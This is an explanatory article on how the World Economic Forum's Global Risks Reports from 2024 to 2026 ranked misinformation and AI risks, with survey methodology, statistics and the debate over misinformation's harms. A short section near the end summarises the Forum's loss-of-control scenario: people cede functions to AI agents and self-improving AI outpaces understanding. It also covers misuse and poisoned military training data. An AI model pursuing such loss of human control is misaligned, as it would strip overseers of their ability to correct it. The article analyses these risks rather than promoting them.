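# AI risks in the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Reports, 2024 to 2026

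## How does the Global Risks Report rank risks, and where did it place the AI-related ones?

The World Economic Forum, a Geneva-based organization, has published the *Global Risks Report* every year since 2006. The report is best known for its ranked list of 33 or 34 dangers to the world, such as extreme weather, inflation, war and pollution. The latest edition, *Global Risks Report 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026), came out on 14 January 2026, five days before the start of the Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, which draws heads of government, company executives and academics. Mark Elsner, who heads the Forum's Global Risks Initiative, says in *Global Risks* (2026) that the report sets the agenda for the discussions there.

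The ranks measure opinion, collected through the Global Risks Perception Survey ("the perception survey" from here on), which the Forum runs each year between August and October. Respondents rate how severe they expect each risk to be over the next two years and over the next ten, and the Forum uses the ratings to rank the risks for each period. Each edition is named for the year it comes out, in January, so the 2026 edition records what respondents thought in August and September 2025.

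Three subjects on the list concern AI. *Misinformation and disinformation* covers persistent false information, deliberate or not, that shifts public opinion towards distrust in facts and authority. Its definition does not mention AI, but the Forum's commentary ties the risk closely to AI-generated content. *Adverse outcomes of AI technologies* ("the AI category") covers any harm, intended or not, that advances in AI cause to individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. *Technological power concentration*, meaning control of key technologies by a few people, companies or states, had its own entry in the 2024 edition. From 2025 the Forum included it in a broader economic entry, *concentration of strategic resources and technologies* ("the merged category").

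The table shows how the AI-related risks ranked in the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Reports for 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each cell gives the two-year rank first, then the ten-year rank.

| Risk | 2024 edition (34 risks) | 2025 edition (33 risks) | 2026 edition (33 risks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 2 / 4 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 29 / 6 | 31 / 6 | 30 / 5 |
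| Technological power concentration | 12 / 12 | no entry | no entry |
| Concentration of strategic resources and technologies | no entry | 12 / 13 | 15 / 11 |

In all three editions, the AI category ranked near the bottom of the list for the two-year outlook and near the top for the ten-year outlook, which is the oddest result here. The changes between editions are much smaller, with no entry moving more than three places in a year. Whether moves of that size mean anything depends on who answers the survey and how the Forum processes the answers.

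### Who answers

The Forum surveys what it calls its multistakeholder communities, which are the companies, universities, governments, international organizations and civil-society groups in its network. The respondents are therefore people the Forum could reach and who chose to reply, not a random sample of the world's population or of its leaders.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
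|---|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | 4 Sept to 9 Oct 2023 | 2 Sept to 18 Oct 2024 | 12 Aug to 22 Sept 2025 |
| Responses received | 1,852 | 1,112 | 1,564 |
| Responses kept | 1,490 | 909 | 1,302 |
| Rated the severity of at least one risk | 1,312 | 780 | 1,105 |
| Business | 48% | 36% | 38% |
| Academia | 19% | 19% | 24% |
| Government | 12% | 17% | 10% |
| Civil society | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| International organizations | 9% | 12% | 10% |
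| Living in Europe | 38% | 40% | 37% |
| Living in Northern America | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Europe and Northern America together account for about 56 per cent of respondents in every edition. Eastern Asia accounts for between 4 and 6 per cent, a very small share for a region so important to making AI. Around 60 per cent of respondents are men.

The Forum describes its respondents as experts and leaders. Many no doubt are, but the Forum does not select them for knowledge of AI. It asks for their area of expertise, but the published profile covers only gender, age, region and type of organization, so readers cannot tell how many of those rating the AI category have ever worked on the subject.

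The global ranking counts every respondent equally, whatever the mix of sectors that year, so a rank can shift because different people replied, even if nobody changed their mind. Business supplied nearly half the respondents in the 2024 edition and little more than a third in the 2025 edition. Sectors also disagree about AI. In the 2024 edition, respondents from business and from government each placed the AI category fifth over ten years, while academics placed it ninth.

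The same volume includes results from the Forum's Executive Opinion Survey ("the executive survey"), which is easy to confuse with the perception survey. For the executive survey, the Forum asks over 11,000 business leaders to pick the five risks most likely to threaten their own country over the next two years. It ranks the risks within each country by number of picks, and the 2026 edition covers 116 economies. The executive survey has no severity rating or ten-year question, and its results do not enter the global ranking. Between March and June 2025, executives in Germany picked the AI category more often than any other risk. A few months later, the same category ranked 30th for the world in the perception survey.

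### From ratings to ranks

Respondents to the perception survey rate the severity of each risk from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. For each period, the Forum takes a simple average of a risk's ratings as its severity score, then ranks the risks by score.

The Forum discards some responses before averaging. It keeps a response only if the respondent answered at least one non-demographic question and spent at least two minutes on the questionnaire. It uses browser cookies to detect multiple submissions, and drops partial responses whose IP address and demographic answers match those of a completed one. These filters removed between 17 and 20 per cent of responses in each of the three editions.

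These filters are loose. To rate severity in full, respondents to the 2024 edition's survey had to give 68 ratings (34 risks over two periods), and this was only one of seven parts. Anyone who finished the whole survey in a little over two minutes cannot have thought for long about any single risk. Someone who answered only one question also counts as a respondent, so the number who rated severity is smaller than the headline sample size.

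There is also some doubt about what the scores measure. The Forum asks for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk. One respondent may take that to mean how bad the event would be if it happened, while another may lower the score to allow for the chance that it never happens. The Forum's glossary does not settle this, since in the 2024 and 2025 editions it explains severity in passing as "likelihood or impact". The two readings hardly differ for inflation, but they differ greatly for a harm that a respondent considers unlikely but enormous, as some people consider an AI catastrophe. The Forum asks no separate question about probability that would show which reading a respondent used.

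Finally, a rank only shows a risk's position relative to the others on the list. The ten highest scores in the 2024 edition averaged 4.3, down from 5.2 the year before. Misinformation ranked first with a score of 4.7, which was below the previous year's top-ten average. Respondents in the 2024 edition also scored 33 of the 34 risks higher over ten years than over two, with inflation the only exception. Misinformation's score was higher over ten years, but its rank fell from first to fifth because other risks' scores rose by more.

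### The question about the coming year

The World Economic Forum also asks respondents which risk is most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale in the year ahead. It ranks the answers to this current-risk question by the share of respondents who chose each one, not by severity. For 2026, 18 per cent chose geoeconomic confrontation (the use of sanctions, tariffs and the like against rivals), which is why the Forum announced it as the year's top risk.

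Results from the 2024 edition cannot be compared with later ones because the Forum changed the question. Respondents to the 2024 edition's survey could choose up to five risks from a special list of 20. Since the 2025 edition, they have chosen one from the main list of 33.

Armed conflict shows why results from the 2024 and 2025 editions are hard to compare. In the 2024 edition, 25 per cent of respondents included an outbreak or escalation of interstate conflict among their five choices, which placed it eighth. In the 2025 edition, respondents chose a single risk, and 23 per cent chose state-based armed conflict, which placed it first. The share fell slightly while the rank rose seven places, and the World Economic Forum reports the change as a climb from eighth to first. Neither figure is a safe guide to whether concern rose or fell, because choosing a risk as one of five is a much weaker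 statement than choosing it above all others, and the newer entry also covers civil wars, coups and terrorism.

The AI-related options also changed. The special list of 20 had an entry for "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", which 53 per cent of respondents chose, second only to extreme weather at 66 per cent. Unlike the main list, it had no entry for adverse outcomes of AI in general. The main list's misinformation entry does not mention AI. The change in format alone made a drop in misinformation's share after 2024 certain. The 2025 and 2026 editions used the same format, so their results can be compared.

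### How much one place is worth

The two-year and ten-year rankings used the same rating scale throughout, so they are the better guide to change. They still have a margin of error, which the Forum does not publish alongside the ranks. For some risks in the 2024 edition, however, it published the full spread of ratings, which is enough to estimate the margin.

For misinformation over two years, the shares of respondents giving each rating from 7 down to 1 were 16, 15, 23, 21, 16, 7 and 1 per cent. (They add up to 99 because of rounding.) The average is

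(7×16 + 6×15 + 5×23 + 4×21 + 3×16 + 2×7 + 1×1) ÷ 99 = 464 ÷ 99 ≈ 4.7,

which matches the published score. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings scatter around the average, is about 1.5. That is a lot of scatter on a seven-point scale: nearly a quarter of respondents gave the top-ranked risk a 3 or lower.

The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the average that the whole population behind it would give. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents. With the 1,312 people who rated severity it comes to 1.5 ÷ √1,312, or about 0.04 of a point. (Using all 1,490 respondents gives the same figure to two decimal places.)

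Interstate armed conflict ranked fifth with a score of 4.2, half a point below misinformation. The expected error in the difference between two such scores is roughly 0.06, about an eighth of that gap, so chance variation in who replied does not explain misinformation's lead.

Lower in the ranking, the scores are close together. Economic downturn, ninth, scored 4.1, and critical change to Earth systems, eleventh, averages about 4.0 when calculated from its published ratings. For the AI category, 29th, the shares of ratings from 7 down to 1 were 5, 7, 16, 20, 23, 21 and 8 per cent, which average about 3.6. Illicit economic activity ranked one place higher despite a calculated average of about 3.5, but the gap is small enough that rounding in the published percentages could reverse the order.

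The 24 places between fifth and 29th span about 0.6 of a point, so one place is worth less than 0.03 of a point on average, which is smaller than the standard error of a single score. A comparison between editions combines the errors of two scores, and the 2025 edition's error is larger because only 780 people rated severity. If ratings varied about as widely that year, the standard error of the difference between the two editions is about 0.07 of a point, or two to three places in this part of the list. The AI category's movement from 29th to 31st to 30th is what one would expect if opinion had not changed.

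Changes to the list of risks add to the uncertainty. In the 2024 edition's two-year ranking, five risks placed below the AI category. The Forum merged two of them, unemployment and terrorist attacks, into other entries the following year. It also added an entry for online harms and separated inequality from lack of economic opportunity. The AI category's ranks of 29th out of 34 and 31st out of 33 therefore come from somewhat different lists.

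Scores in the upper part of the ten-year ranking are further apart. In the 2024 edition, the AI category was sixth with 5.3 and lack of economic opportunity was 11th with 4.9, an average difference of about 0.08 points per place. Even so, the AI category's rise from sixth to fifth in the 2026 edition is weak evidence of rising concern, because it is about the size of the error in a year-on-year comparison.

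These calculations assume that the Forum drew its respondents at random, which it did not. The standard error covers only random sampling variation, not changes in the mix of sectors or any differences between people who answer Forum surveys and people who ignore them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Large differences are still meaningful despite these doubts. Geoeconomic confrontation rose from ninth to first in the two-year ranking between the 2025 and 2026 editions, and only a very unusual sample would produce that by chance. The evidence for the gap between the AI category's two-year and ten-year ranks is stronger still. In the 2024 edition, its average rating was about 3.6 over two years and 5.3 over ten, a difference of some 40 times the standard error. Practically the same people gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, so a change in the sample or the list of risks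 can't explain the gap.

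## Why did misinformation rank first in 2024 and 2025 and second in 2026?

The survey first listed misinformation and disinformation as a risk in the 2023 edition, where it ranked 16th over two years. It rose 15 places to first in the 2024 edition. That change is much larger than its later fall to second, and too large for chance variation in who replied to explain.

### From 16th to first

The timing suggests that generative AI and upcoming elections raised concern about misinformation. Respondents for the 2023 edition answered in autumn 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the next survey, in September 2023, respondents had seen most of a year of chatbots, voice cloning and image generators, and a series of large elections was approaching. They rated severity only with a number, so this explanation is an inference, but the World Economic Forum gave roughly the same one.

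The Forum's first reason was that simple interfaces to large AI models let people clone a voice or build a counterfeit website without special skills. It expected campaigns to become more personal and to spread through messaging services such as WhatsApp, where outsiders can't easily see them. It doubted that labelling AI content would help much, because many labels are invisible to the viewer and a video can still make people angry even when they know it is fabricated.

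Close to three billion people were due to vote over the following two years, in countries including India, the United States, Indonesia, Mexico and the United Kingdom. The Forum worried mainly that if many voters believed that lies had decided an election, they might refuse to accept the new government as legitimate. It thought this could lead to unrest, violence or even terrorism.

It also described a loop between false information and polarization, the two risks that respondents linked most strongly. People in a divided society more readily believe claims that suit their own side, whether true or false, and the false ones divide them further. Once people expect fakes, suggesting that a genuine recording is fake may be enough to make them doubt it.

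In the same chapter, the Forum warned that governments fighting misinformation can use the power to decide what counts as true against journalists and opponents. It noted that people had already been imprisoned in Belarus and Nicaragua, and had died in Myanmar and Iran, for what they said online. *Misinformed about misinformation*, an article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, cites Committee to Protect Journalists figures that governments have arrested or imprisoned more than 120 journalists under misinformation laws since 2016.

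Misinformation's rise in the 2024 ranking does not show that respondents rated it as more severe than they had a year earlier. Scores fell across the list in that edition, so a risk could move up if its score stayed the same. The score for geoeconomic confrontation, for example, fell enough to move it out of the top ten, to 14th.

Some accounts of the ranking also mistake the top risk for one specific to AI. Chan's Associated Press story, *AI-powered misinformation is the world's biggest short-term threat, Davos report says*, described it as false information "supercharged" by AI. *Misleading Panic over Misinformation*, a critique from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, describes it in much the same way. The entry that ranked first for severity covers false information from any source, and the AI-generated kind was an option only in the question about the coming year.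 The mistake is easy to make because the Forum's commentary puts so much weight on AI.

### A second year in first place

The survey for the 2025 edition ran in September and October 2024, after the elections in India, Mexico, the European Union and the United Kingdom but before the American election in November. Misinformation stayed first, and its score probably changed little from 4.7 the year before. The World Economic Forum gives a score of 4.6 for societal polarization, which ranked fourth, so misinformation must have scored at least 4.6.

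The 2025 edition's section on technology and polarization covers three dangers, the first of which is the volume of misinformation. Generative AI lets state agencies, activists and criminals automate their campaigns, and it also produces unintended errors. The Forum connects this with low trust in the media, citing a 47-country survey in which only 40 per cent of people said they trusted most news.

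The second danger is algorithmic bias, meaning unfair results from automated decisions. For example, a hiring model may learn from past candidates who were all of one gender or nationality. The Forum was particularly concerned about bias against people's political views. Software can increasingly work out these views from people's online activity, and they could then affect whether someone gets a public-sector job or a loan.

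Surveillance is the third. Cameras, sensors and social media record more of people's lives, AI makes the records easier to search, and governments in polarized societies may have more reason to search them. Respondents seem to have shared this concern, since censorship and surveillance rose five places to 16th in the two-year ranking.

Only the first of these does much to explain why misinformation ranked first. A hiring model that favours men doesn't spread false information, and under the survey's definitions it fits better in the AI category. Surveillance has its own entry. The section is better read as an essay on technology in divided societies than as an account of what respondents were rating.

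### Overtaken in 2026

The World Economic Forum says geoeconomic confrontation rose to first place in the 2026 edition because of a year of uncertainty over trade policy and the growing use of sanctions, capital restrictions and control of supply chains as weapons.

In 2026, only geoeconomic confrontation overtook misinformation, which stayed ahead of the other 31 risks. Extreme weather, second the year before, fell to fourth. This ranking is consistent with unchanged concern about misinformation and a surge in concern about trade and sanctions. The Forum's commentary gives ranks and not scores, so concern about misinformation may have risen or fallen modestly, but the fall to second is not evidence that respondents had become less worried about it.

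Misinformation also fell one place in the question about the coming year, from fourth to fifth, with 7 per cent of respondents choosing it for 2026. Societal polarization, which ranked fourth, had the same percentage.

In the ten-year ranking, misinformation instead rose from fifth to fourth, again because another risk moved. Natural resource shortages fell from fourth to sixth, which moved misinformation up to fourth and the AI category up to fifth. The three environmental risks at the top kept their order.

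Younger respondents to the 2026 edition's survey were more concerned about misinformation than about geoeconomic confrontation over the next two years, the reverse of the overall result. But the age groups are small. Only 122 people under 30 took part in the 2025 edition's survey, so a one-place difference within such a group could easily be due to chance.

### What business leaders say about their own countries

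The executive survey shows a clearer change. In the 2025 edition, misinformation was among the top ten risks in 43 of 121 economies, or 36 per cent. In the 2026 edition, this rose to 67 of 116, or 58 per cent. The World Economic Forum reports that misinformation ranked first in four of them. Executives' concern about misinformation in their own economies appears to have spread in the same year that it fell from first to second in the global ranking.

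There are large differences between countries. For the 2024 edition, the Forum published misinformation's place in several countries and regions that were about to vote:

| Country or region | Misinformation's rank among 36 national risks, 2024 edition |
|---|---|
| India | 1 |
| United States | 6 |
| European Union | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 11 |
| Mexico | 11 |
| Indonesia | 18 |
| South Africa | 22 |

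An approaching election was clearly not enough to put misinformation at the top of executives' lists, and a country's wealth seems to matter more. In the 2025 edition, executives in high-income countries were generally more likely to name misinformation than those in poorer countries, although India was again among the exceptions. In the 2026 edition, misinformation ranked second in Northern America and in the top three in Europe and Eastern Asia.

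Respondents to the perception survey ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, but business leaders in most of the places in the table ranked at least five other risks above it at home. The two surveys asked different people different questions, which must explain part of the gap. People may also find misinformation more alarming as a global problem than as a problem in their own country.

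### Does misinformation deserve its rank?

Many researchers think the danger is overstated. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, Nature, 2024) reviewed the evidence and disputed three common beliefs: that most people see a lot of false content, that algorithms are the main reason they see it, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarization.

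Much of their case rests on evidence that misinformation is a small share of what people see online. Facebook reported that posts from Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, a figure that journalists repeated widely, but those posts made up 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Across the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, untrustworthy websites accounted for between 0.1 and 4.4 per cent of web traffic on average from 2017 to 2021. Americans, meanwhile, estimate that 65 per cent of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

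People encounter this material unevenly, which averages don't show. Around the 2016 election, 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious websites. Budak and colleagues argue that these users mostly hold strong views already and seek out such content, while recommendation algorithms on average nudge people towards more moderate material. This fits poorly with the Forum's claim that algorithms play a large part in making people's views of the world diverge.

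The philosopher Daniel Williams argues in *Misinformation is the symptom, not the disease* that false beliefs often reflect a deeper public malaise, and that debunking and censorship won't cure that malaise. The Forum's survey can't determine which causes the other. Its respondents see polarization and misinformation as reinforcing each other, and in the 2026 edition they named polarization as a contributor to misinformation, which is at least compatible with Williams's view.

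Other researchers reject this position. In *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) reply to the sceptics and call the fight against misinformation urgent. Their reply appeared in the same issue of Nature as the review by Budak and colleagues. In a longer article, *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) dispute the two main sceptical claims, that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on political outcomes or behaviour. They worry in particular that policymakers will take the sceptics' findings as permission to ignore the problem.

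One defence is that a false claim can do great damage without coming from a dubious website. Lewandowsky (2024), in *Truth and democracy in an era of misinformation*, points to the baseless allegations of fraud in the 2020 American election. Most of the studies that Budak and colleagues reviewed would largely miss such a case because they count visits to websites with a bad reputation, not the audience of respectable outlets that report a politician's false claim. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss false articles on trustworthy sites, and that politicians and the media also expose people to misinformation.

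Harm can also build up slowly. The Public Accountant's *Disinformation damages democracy, but perhaps not in the way you think* argues that gradual changes in a society's shared narratives are a greater danger than small shifts in opinion before an election. This is plausible but very hard to test, because when a whole country's beliefs change, there is no unaffected group for comparison.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Budak and colleagues accept that the heaviest consumers of false and extreme content pose a real risk, and want platforms held accountable for it. They also say that harms may be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where there is much less research. That matters because the Forum's ranking is global, and India came first in the executive survey. Most of their exposure figures date from 2016 to 2021, before generative AI was in wide use.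 The figures are good evidence that earlier alarms were exaggerated, but much weaker evidence about the years the Forum's respondents were asked to judge.

The Forum's definition poses a further difficulty because it covers only false information that shifts public opinion "in a significant way", which is the effect that sceptics doubt. Since respondents to the survey can rate how bad a risk would be without considering how likely it is, someone who fully agreed with Budak and colleagues could still give misinformation a 7.

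### The evidence from elections

Elections were central to the Forum's case in 2024. The best-documented example of election misinformation is still the Russian campaign of 2016. Budak and colleagues report research which found that 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to Russian influence accounts, and that exposure was not associated with changes in attitudes or voting behaviour. Erik Nisbet, a communications researcher at Northwestern University, told Nature that there was "a lot of moral panic" about misinformation. Research has generally found it very difficult to persuade people to change their vote, whether with true messages or false ones.

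For more recent elections, the Forum relies mainly on examples. In the 2026 edition, it says deepfakes (realistic but fabricated video, images or audio) were still relatively new in the 2024 elections and have become more influential since. It lists recent elections in the United States, Ireland, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Japan, India and Argentina in which fabricated content depicted events that never happened or discredited candidates. These examples show that deepfakes are now a normal part of campaigns in very different countries, but not how many voters saw or believed them or whether they changed any result.

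The Forum also cites a finding that 87 per cent of people in the United Kingdom are concerned about deepfakes affecting election results, and a Reuters Institute survey in which 58 per cent of respondents were concerned about telling truth from falsehood in online news. These figures measure worry about misinformation, which can far exceed exposure to it, as the American estimate of 65 per cent suggests. But the worry may itself do harm because people who suspect everything, although hard to fool with a fake, are also hard to convince with a genuine recording, and a politician caught on tape can exploit their doubt.

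Romania is the strongest case for taking the threat to elections seriously. The authorities there annulled the 2024 presidential election over a suspected disinformation campaign, without needing proof of how many votes had changed. This is close to what the Forum had warned about, a loss of legitimacy more than a swing in votes. But the annulment came after the 2025 edition's survey had closed, so it can't have helped keep misinformation in first place that year.

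### How politicians and researchers used the ranking

Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, used the first-place result in a political speech within a week of its publication. She opened her address at Davos on 16 January 2024, *Special Address by President von der Leyen at the World Economic Forum* (2024), by calling the report "a stunning and sobering read". She said the top concern of "the global business community" for the next two years was disinformation and misinformation, ahead of conflict and climate. The Forum then publicized her remarks in a press release, *European Commission President Outlines Vision for Collaboration in Face of Polarization* (2024).

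She misdescribed the survey in a way that helped her call for business and government to work together. Only 48 per cent of the respondents came from business. When the Forum asked business leaders about threats to their own countries, those in the European Union ranked misinformation eighth.

Later in the speech she returned to what she called the report's "number one concern" to introduce the Digital Services Act, the EU law that sets out large platforms' responsibilities for the content they promote. The ranking gave her a reason to present the law as an answer to the world's most pressing problem, but it did not prompt the law, which was already in place. She said that disinformation had been a priority since the start of her mandate.

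Researchers have also cited the ranking, with varying care. Lewandowsky cites it in *Science* to show that concern about misinformation is widespread, which is a fair use of an opinion survey. Scientific American's *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health* treats the report as showing that the world must prepare against disinformation and the people who spread it. It dismisses as disingenuous the complaint that the ranking is a pretext for censorship. That complaint deserves a better answer, because the Forum had itself warned that governments might use the fight against false information to silence critics.

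## Why does AI rank about 30th over two years but fifth or sixth over ten?

Misinformation ranks near the top of the list over both two years and ten, while the AI category does so only over ten. In the 2026 edition, the AI category ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the biggest rise between the two periods for any of the 33 risks.

Both ranks come from the same questionnaire. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, AI moved up by one place in each list. The business news site Quartz mistook the gap between the two lists for a change since the year before, reporting that AI had moved from 30th place "last year" to fifth "this time around".

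### A category with almost no examples

Before the 2024 edition, the Forum included AI in an entry on frontier technologies. It then gave AI its own entry and left biotechnology, quantum computing, geoengineering and brain-computer interfaces in the old one.

The new entry's definition gives generative AI as its only example, while many other entries list what they include. One respondent may therefore be rating the risk of chatbots giving bad medical advice while another is rating the risk of human extinction, and the average combines their ratings.

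A respondent who read the World Economic Forum's definitions closely might find that much of what newspapers call AI risk also fits under other headings. The Forum lists "displacement due to automation" under lack of economic opportunity or unemployment. Fabricated content belongs under misinformation, and online fraud under cyber insecurity.

### How big the gap is

For the 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum published the full spread of ratings for the AI category. The table shows the percentage of respondents who gave each rating.

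| Period | 1 (low) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (high) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next two years | 6 | 22 | 26 | 21 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 3.50 |
| Next ten years | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 22 | 23 | 28 | 5.28 |

About half of respondents gave AI a 6 or a 7 over ten years. Over two years, only 9 per cent did, and more than half gave it a 3 or lower.

AI climbs more places than any other risk between the two-year and ten-year rankings, but the World Economic Forum notes that biodiversity loss worsens most in severity score. Biodiversity loss had less room to climb because it started from a higher rank.

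These scores are almost the same as in the 2024 edition, where AI averaged about 3.6 over two years and 5.3 over ten, and the differences are no larger than chance would produce. Respondents gave the earlier ratings in September 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and the later ones in the late summer of 2025, after two years of rapid progress. If people in 2023 had expected serious harm at a fixed date around 2033, that date would have been two years closer by 2025, and the two-year score might have started to rise. It didn't, but two years is a short time for such a test, and many of the respondents were probably different people.

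### Distant harms, or harms that respondents count elsewhere

The simplest explanation is that most respondents think AI's serious harms are years away. The rest of the ten-year ranking fits this explanation. Its top three risks are extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems, which people expect to worsen gradually. Geoeconomic confrontation and armed conflict, which were already happening in 2025, rank first and fifth over two years, but neither is in the top ten over ten years.

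Respondents must also expect AI in particular to do a lot of damage eventually, because distance alone can't explain its higher ten-year rank. Quantum computing and geoengineering are at least as remote from most people's lives, but the frontier technologies entry that covers them only rises from 33rd over two years to 25th over ten.

Another possibility is that respondents worry about AI now but record the worry under other entries. When the World Economic Forum asked which risks trigger which others, misinformation and cyber insecurity, which rank second and sixth over two years, were among the risks that respondents connected most closely with the AI category. In Risk & Insurance's *Business Leaders Elevate Social and Technology Risks Alongside Economic Concerns* (2025), Andrew George of the insurance broker Marsh also attributes the spread of misinformation partly to the rise of AI. Similarly,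 a respondent worried about autonomous weapons might reasonably record that worry under armed conflict.

This would explain a low score, but not a rise of 1.8 points between the two periods. Respondents scored the same 33 entries for both, so anyone who counted deepfakes as misinformation over two years could do the same over ten. It could explain the rise only if the harms left in the AI category are mostly long-term, which is plausible. Deepfakes and cyberattacks already happen and fall under other entries, while loss of human control over AI has no other entry and few people expect it by 2028. The most likely explanation is therefore a mixture of the two, but nobody can check because the Forum doesn't ask respondents what they had in mind.

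### Eighth for the coming year

AI ranks higher on the current-risk question, which asks respondents to pick one risk for the coming year, than it does over two years. In the 2025 edition, 2 per cent chose AI, which put it in about 13th place. In the 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum reports that 4 per cent chose it, which put it eighth.

This seems inconsistent with AI's 30th place over two years, because the coming year is part of those two years. AI also ranked ahead of cyber insecurity, which 3 per cent chose, although cyber insecurity is 24 places above AI in the two-year list.

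The two-year ranking uses the average of all ratings, including those from the majority who rated AI at 3 or lower. The current-risk ranking counts only how many respondents chose each risk above all others. AI came eighth with 4 per cent of 1,302 respondents, or about 50 people. Roughly 100 people rated AI at 6 or 7 over two years, which is more than enough to put it eighth without moving the average much. The wording also differs, since only the current-risk question explicitly asks about likelihood.

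The doubling from 2 to 4 per cent is probably real, because it is larger than chance alone would usually produce, though the Forum rounds its percentages and the numbers are small (about 20 people chose AI the year before). So in 2025 most respondents still thought AI's harms were some way off, while a small but growing minority thought a crisis could come within months. The 4 per cent may understate that minority, because someone worried about AI-generated lies or AI in warfare could choose misinformation or armed conflict instead.

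### What the Forum has written about AI

The three editions include two chapters on AI. The first, "AI in charge", appeared in the 2024 edition. The World Economic Forum later described its focus as market concentration, inequality between those who own AI technologies and those who do not, and the use of AI in geopolitical and military conflict.

In the 2025 edition, the Forum noted AI's low two-year rank and warned against complacency. But it included no chapter on AI as a whole and discussed it mainly in the section on technology and polarization.

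In the 2026 edition, the Forum returned to the subject with "AI at large", an eight-page chapter of mostly worst-case scenarios for the next decade. The chapter starts with jobs and cites widely differing estimates. One is that 170 million jobs would be created and 92 million displaced worldwide by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. Another is that AI would eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent.

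In the World Economic Forum's pessimistic case, companies replace workers faster than new roles appear, and the gains go to highly skilled workers and owners of capital. Incomes fall for much of the middle class, so people spend less, which could cause a recession. Governments already deep in debt lose tax revenue just when they need to support the unemployed. The Forum calls the result a permanently "K-shaped" economy, in which some people's fortunes rise while others' fall. It also expects a stronger political reaction than in past waves of automation, because managers and professionals have more access to politicians and the media than factory workers did.

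The next scenario is a loss of purpose, which the Forum thinks many people, especially the young, could suffer even if a government paid everyone a basic income out of the profits from AI. It cites evidence that unemployment is associated with depression and anxiety even in countries with welfare states. The same pages cover loneliness, weaker critical thinking, air pollution from data centres and a public that can no longer agree on facts. The Forum says little about which of these very different problems are likely.

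In the military scenario, an automated early-warning system could mistake a missile test for an attack and set off an adversary's automated defences before any leader had time to intervene. Enemies could also corrupt the data used to train a military system or fabricate orders from commanders. Each country may see these dangers and still deploy such systems quickly because it fears its rivals will do so first.

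### Loss of control, misuse and alignment

The World Economic Forum calls loss of control the "ultimate threat to societies", but gives it only two paragraphs in "AI at large" and leaves it out of the summary at the start of the chapter. It describes a gradual process in which people hand over one function after another to AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure until they have little influence over the economy or government. It adds that companies that use AI to develop better AI could stop understanding their own systems, and that progress could then outrun regulation.

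Catastrophic misuse gets about as much attention. The Forum says AI may eventually help small groups design biological weapons or attack infrastructure, giving them destructive power that only the strongest states used to have.

The 2024 chapter does not discuss alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It comes closest when it remarks that military systems may behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those they were trained in. This omission is serious because people's ability to keep control of very capable systems depends largely on solving that problem. The Forum's own summary of the chapter's focus does not mention loss of control.

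The recommendations mostly concern work and welfare. The World Economic Forum wants governments and businesses to pay for retraining, encourage new jobs and support the workers most at risk. It suggests that governments watch labour markets for signs of trouble, much as they do financial markets. It turns to safety only at the end, where it calls for international minimum standards, particularly for military, biometric and large-scale decision-making systems. It says this would require cooperation like that on nuclear and biological weapons. It proposes nothing specific about AI that develops AI, although it has just named this as a way to lose control.

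### Countries where AI already ranks high

The executive survey also asks about the next two years, and AI ranks far above 30th in some countries. In the 2026 edition, it was among the top five national risks in 20 of the 116 economies.

| AI's rank among national risks | Economies |
|---|---|
| 1 | Germany, Kuwait, Viet Nam |
| 2 | Ghana, Saudi Arabia |
| 3 | Indonesia, North Macedonia, Oman, Rwanda, United Arab Emirates |
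| 4 | Georgia, Malaysia, Philippines, Thailand, United States |
| 5 | Belgium, Kenya, Kosovo, Romania, South Korea |

It is hard to find a single pattern in the list. It includes four Gulf states and the United States, home to several of the leading AI companies. It also includes five countries in South-Eastern Asia, where the World Economic Forum ranks AI fourth for the region as a whole. But AI is not in the top five in the United Kingdom, France, India or Japan, and mainland China is not among the economies listed. AI also missed the top five for the G20 countries as a group, according to Risk & Insurance.

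Each country's result is uncertain, because only about 95 executives took part per economy on average and the Forum doesn't publish how many picked each risk. A few different answers might have moved AI several places in Germany or Ghana. Still, 20 countries are too many to dismiss, and their results show that many business leaders do not see AI as a problem only for the 2030s.

### Surveys that ask differently

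The German insurer Allianz (2026) released its own annual ranking, the Allianz Risk Barometer, on 14 January 2026, the same day the Forum published its 2026 edition. Allianz asked 3,338 risk experts from 97 countries and territories to choose up to three risks for an industry. AI came second with 32 per cent of responses, behind cyber incidents with 42 per cent.

Allianz's second place for AI and the Forum's 30th can both be right, because Allianz asks about danger to businesses and the Forum asks about danger to the world. A failed software project or a lawsuit over a chatbot's advice can hurt a company badly without being a global risk. The categories also differ. Allianz names implementation problems, legal liability and misinformation as examples of AI risk, so its respondents could count misinformation under AI, while the Forum lists it separately. This gives some support to the idea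 that the Forum's AI category ranks low over two years partly because other categories cover AI's most immediate harms.

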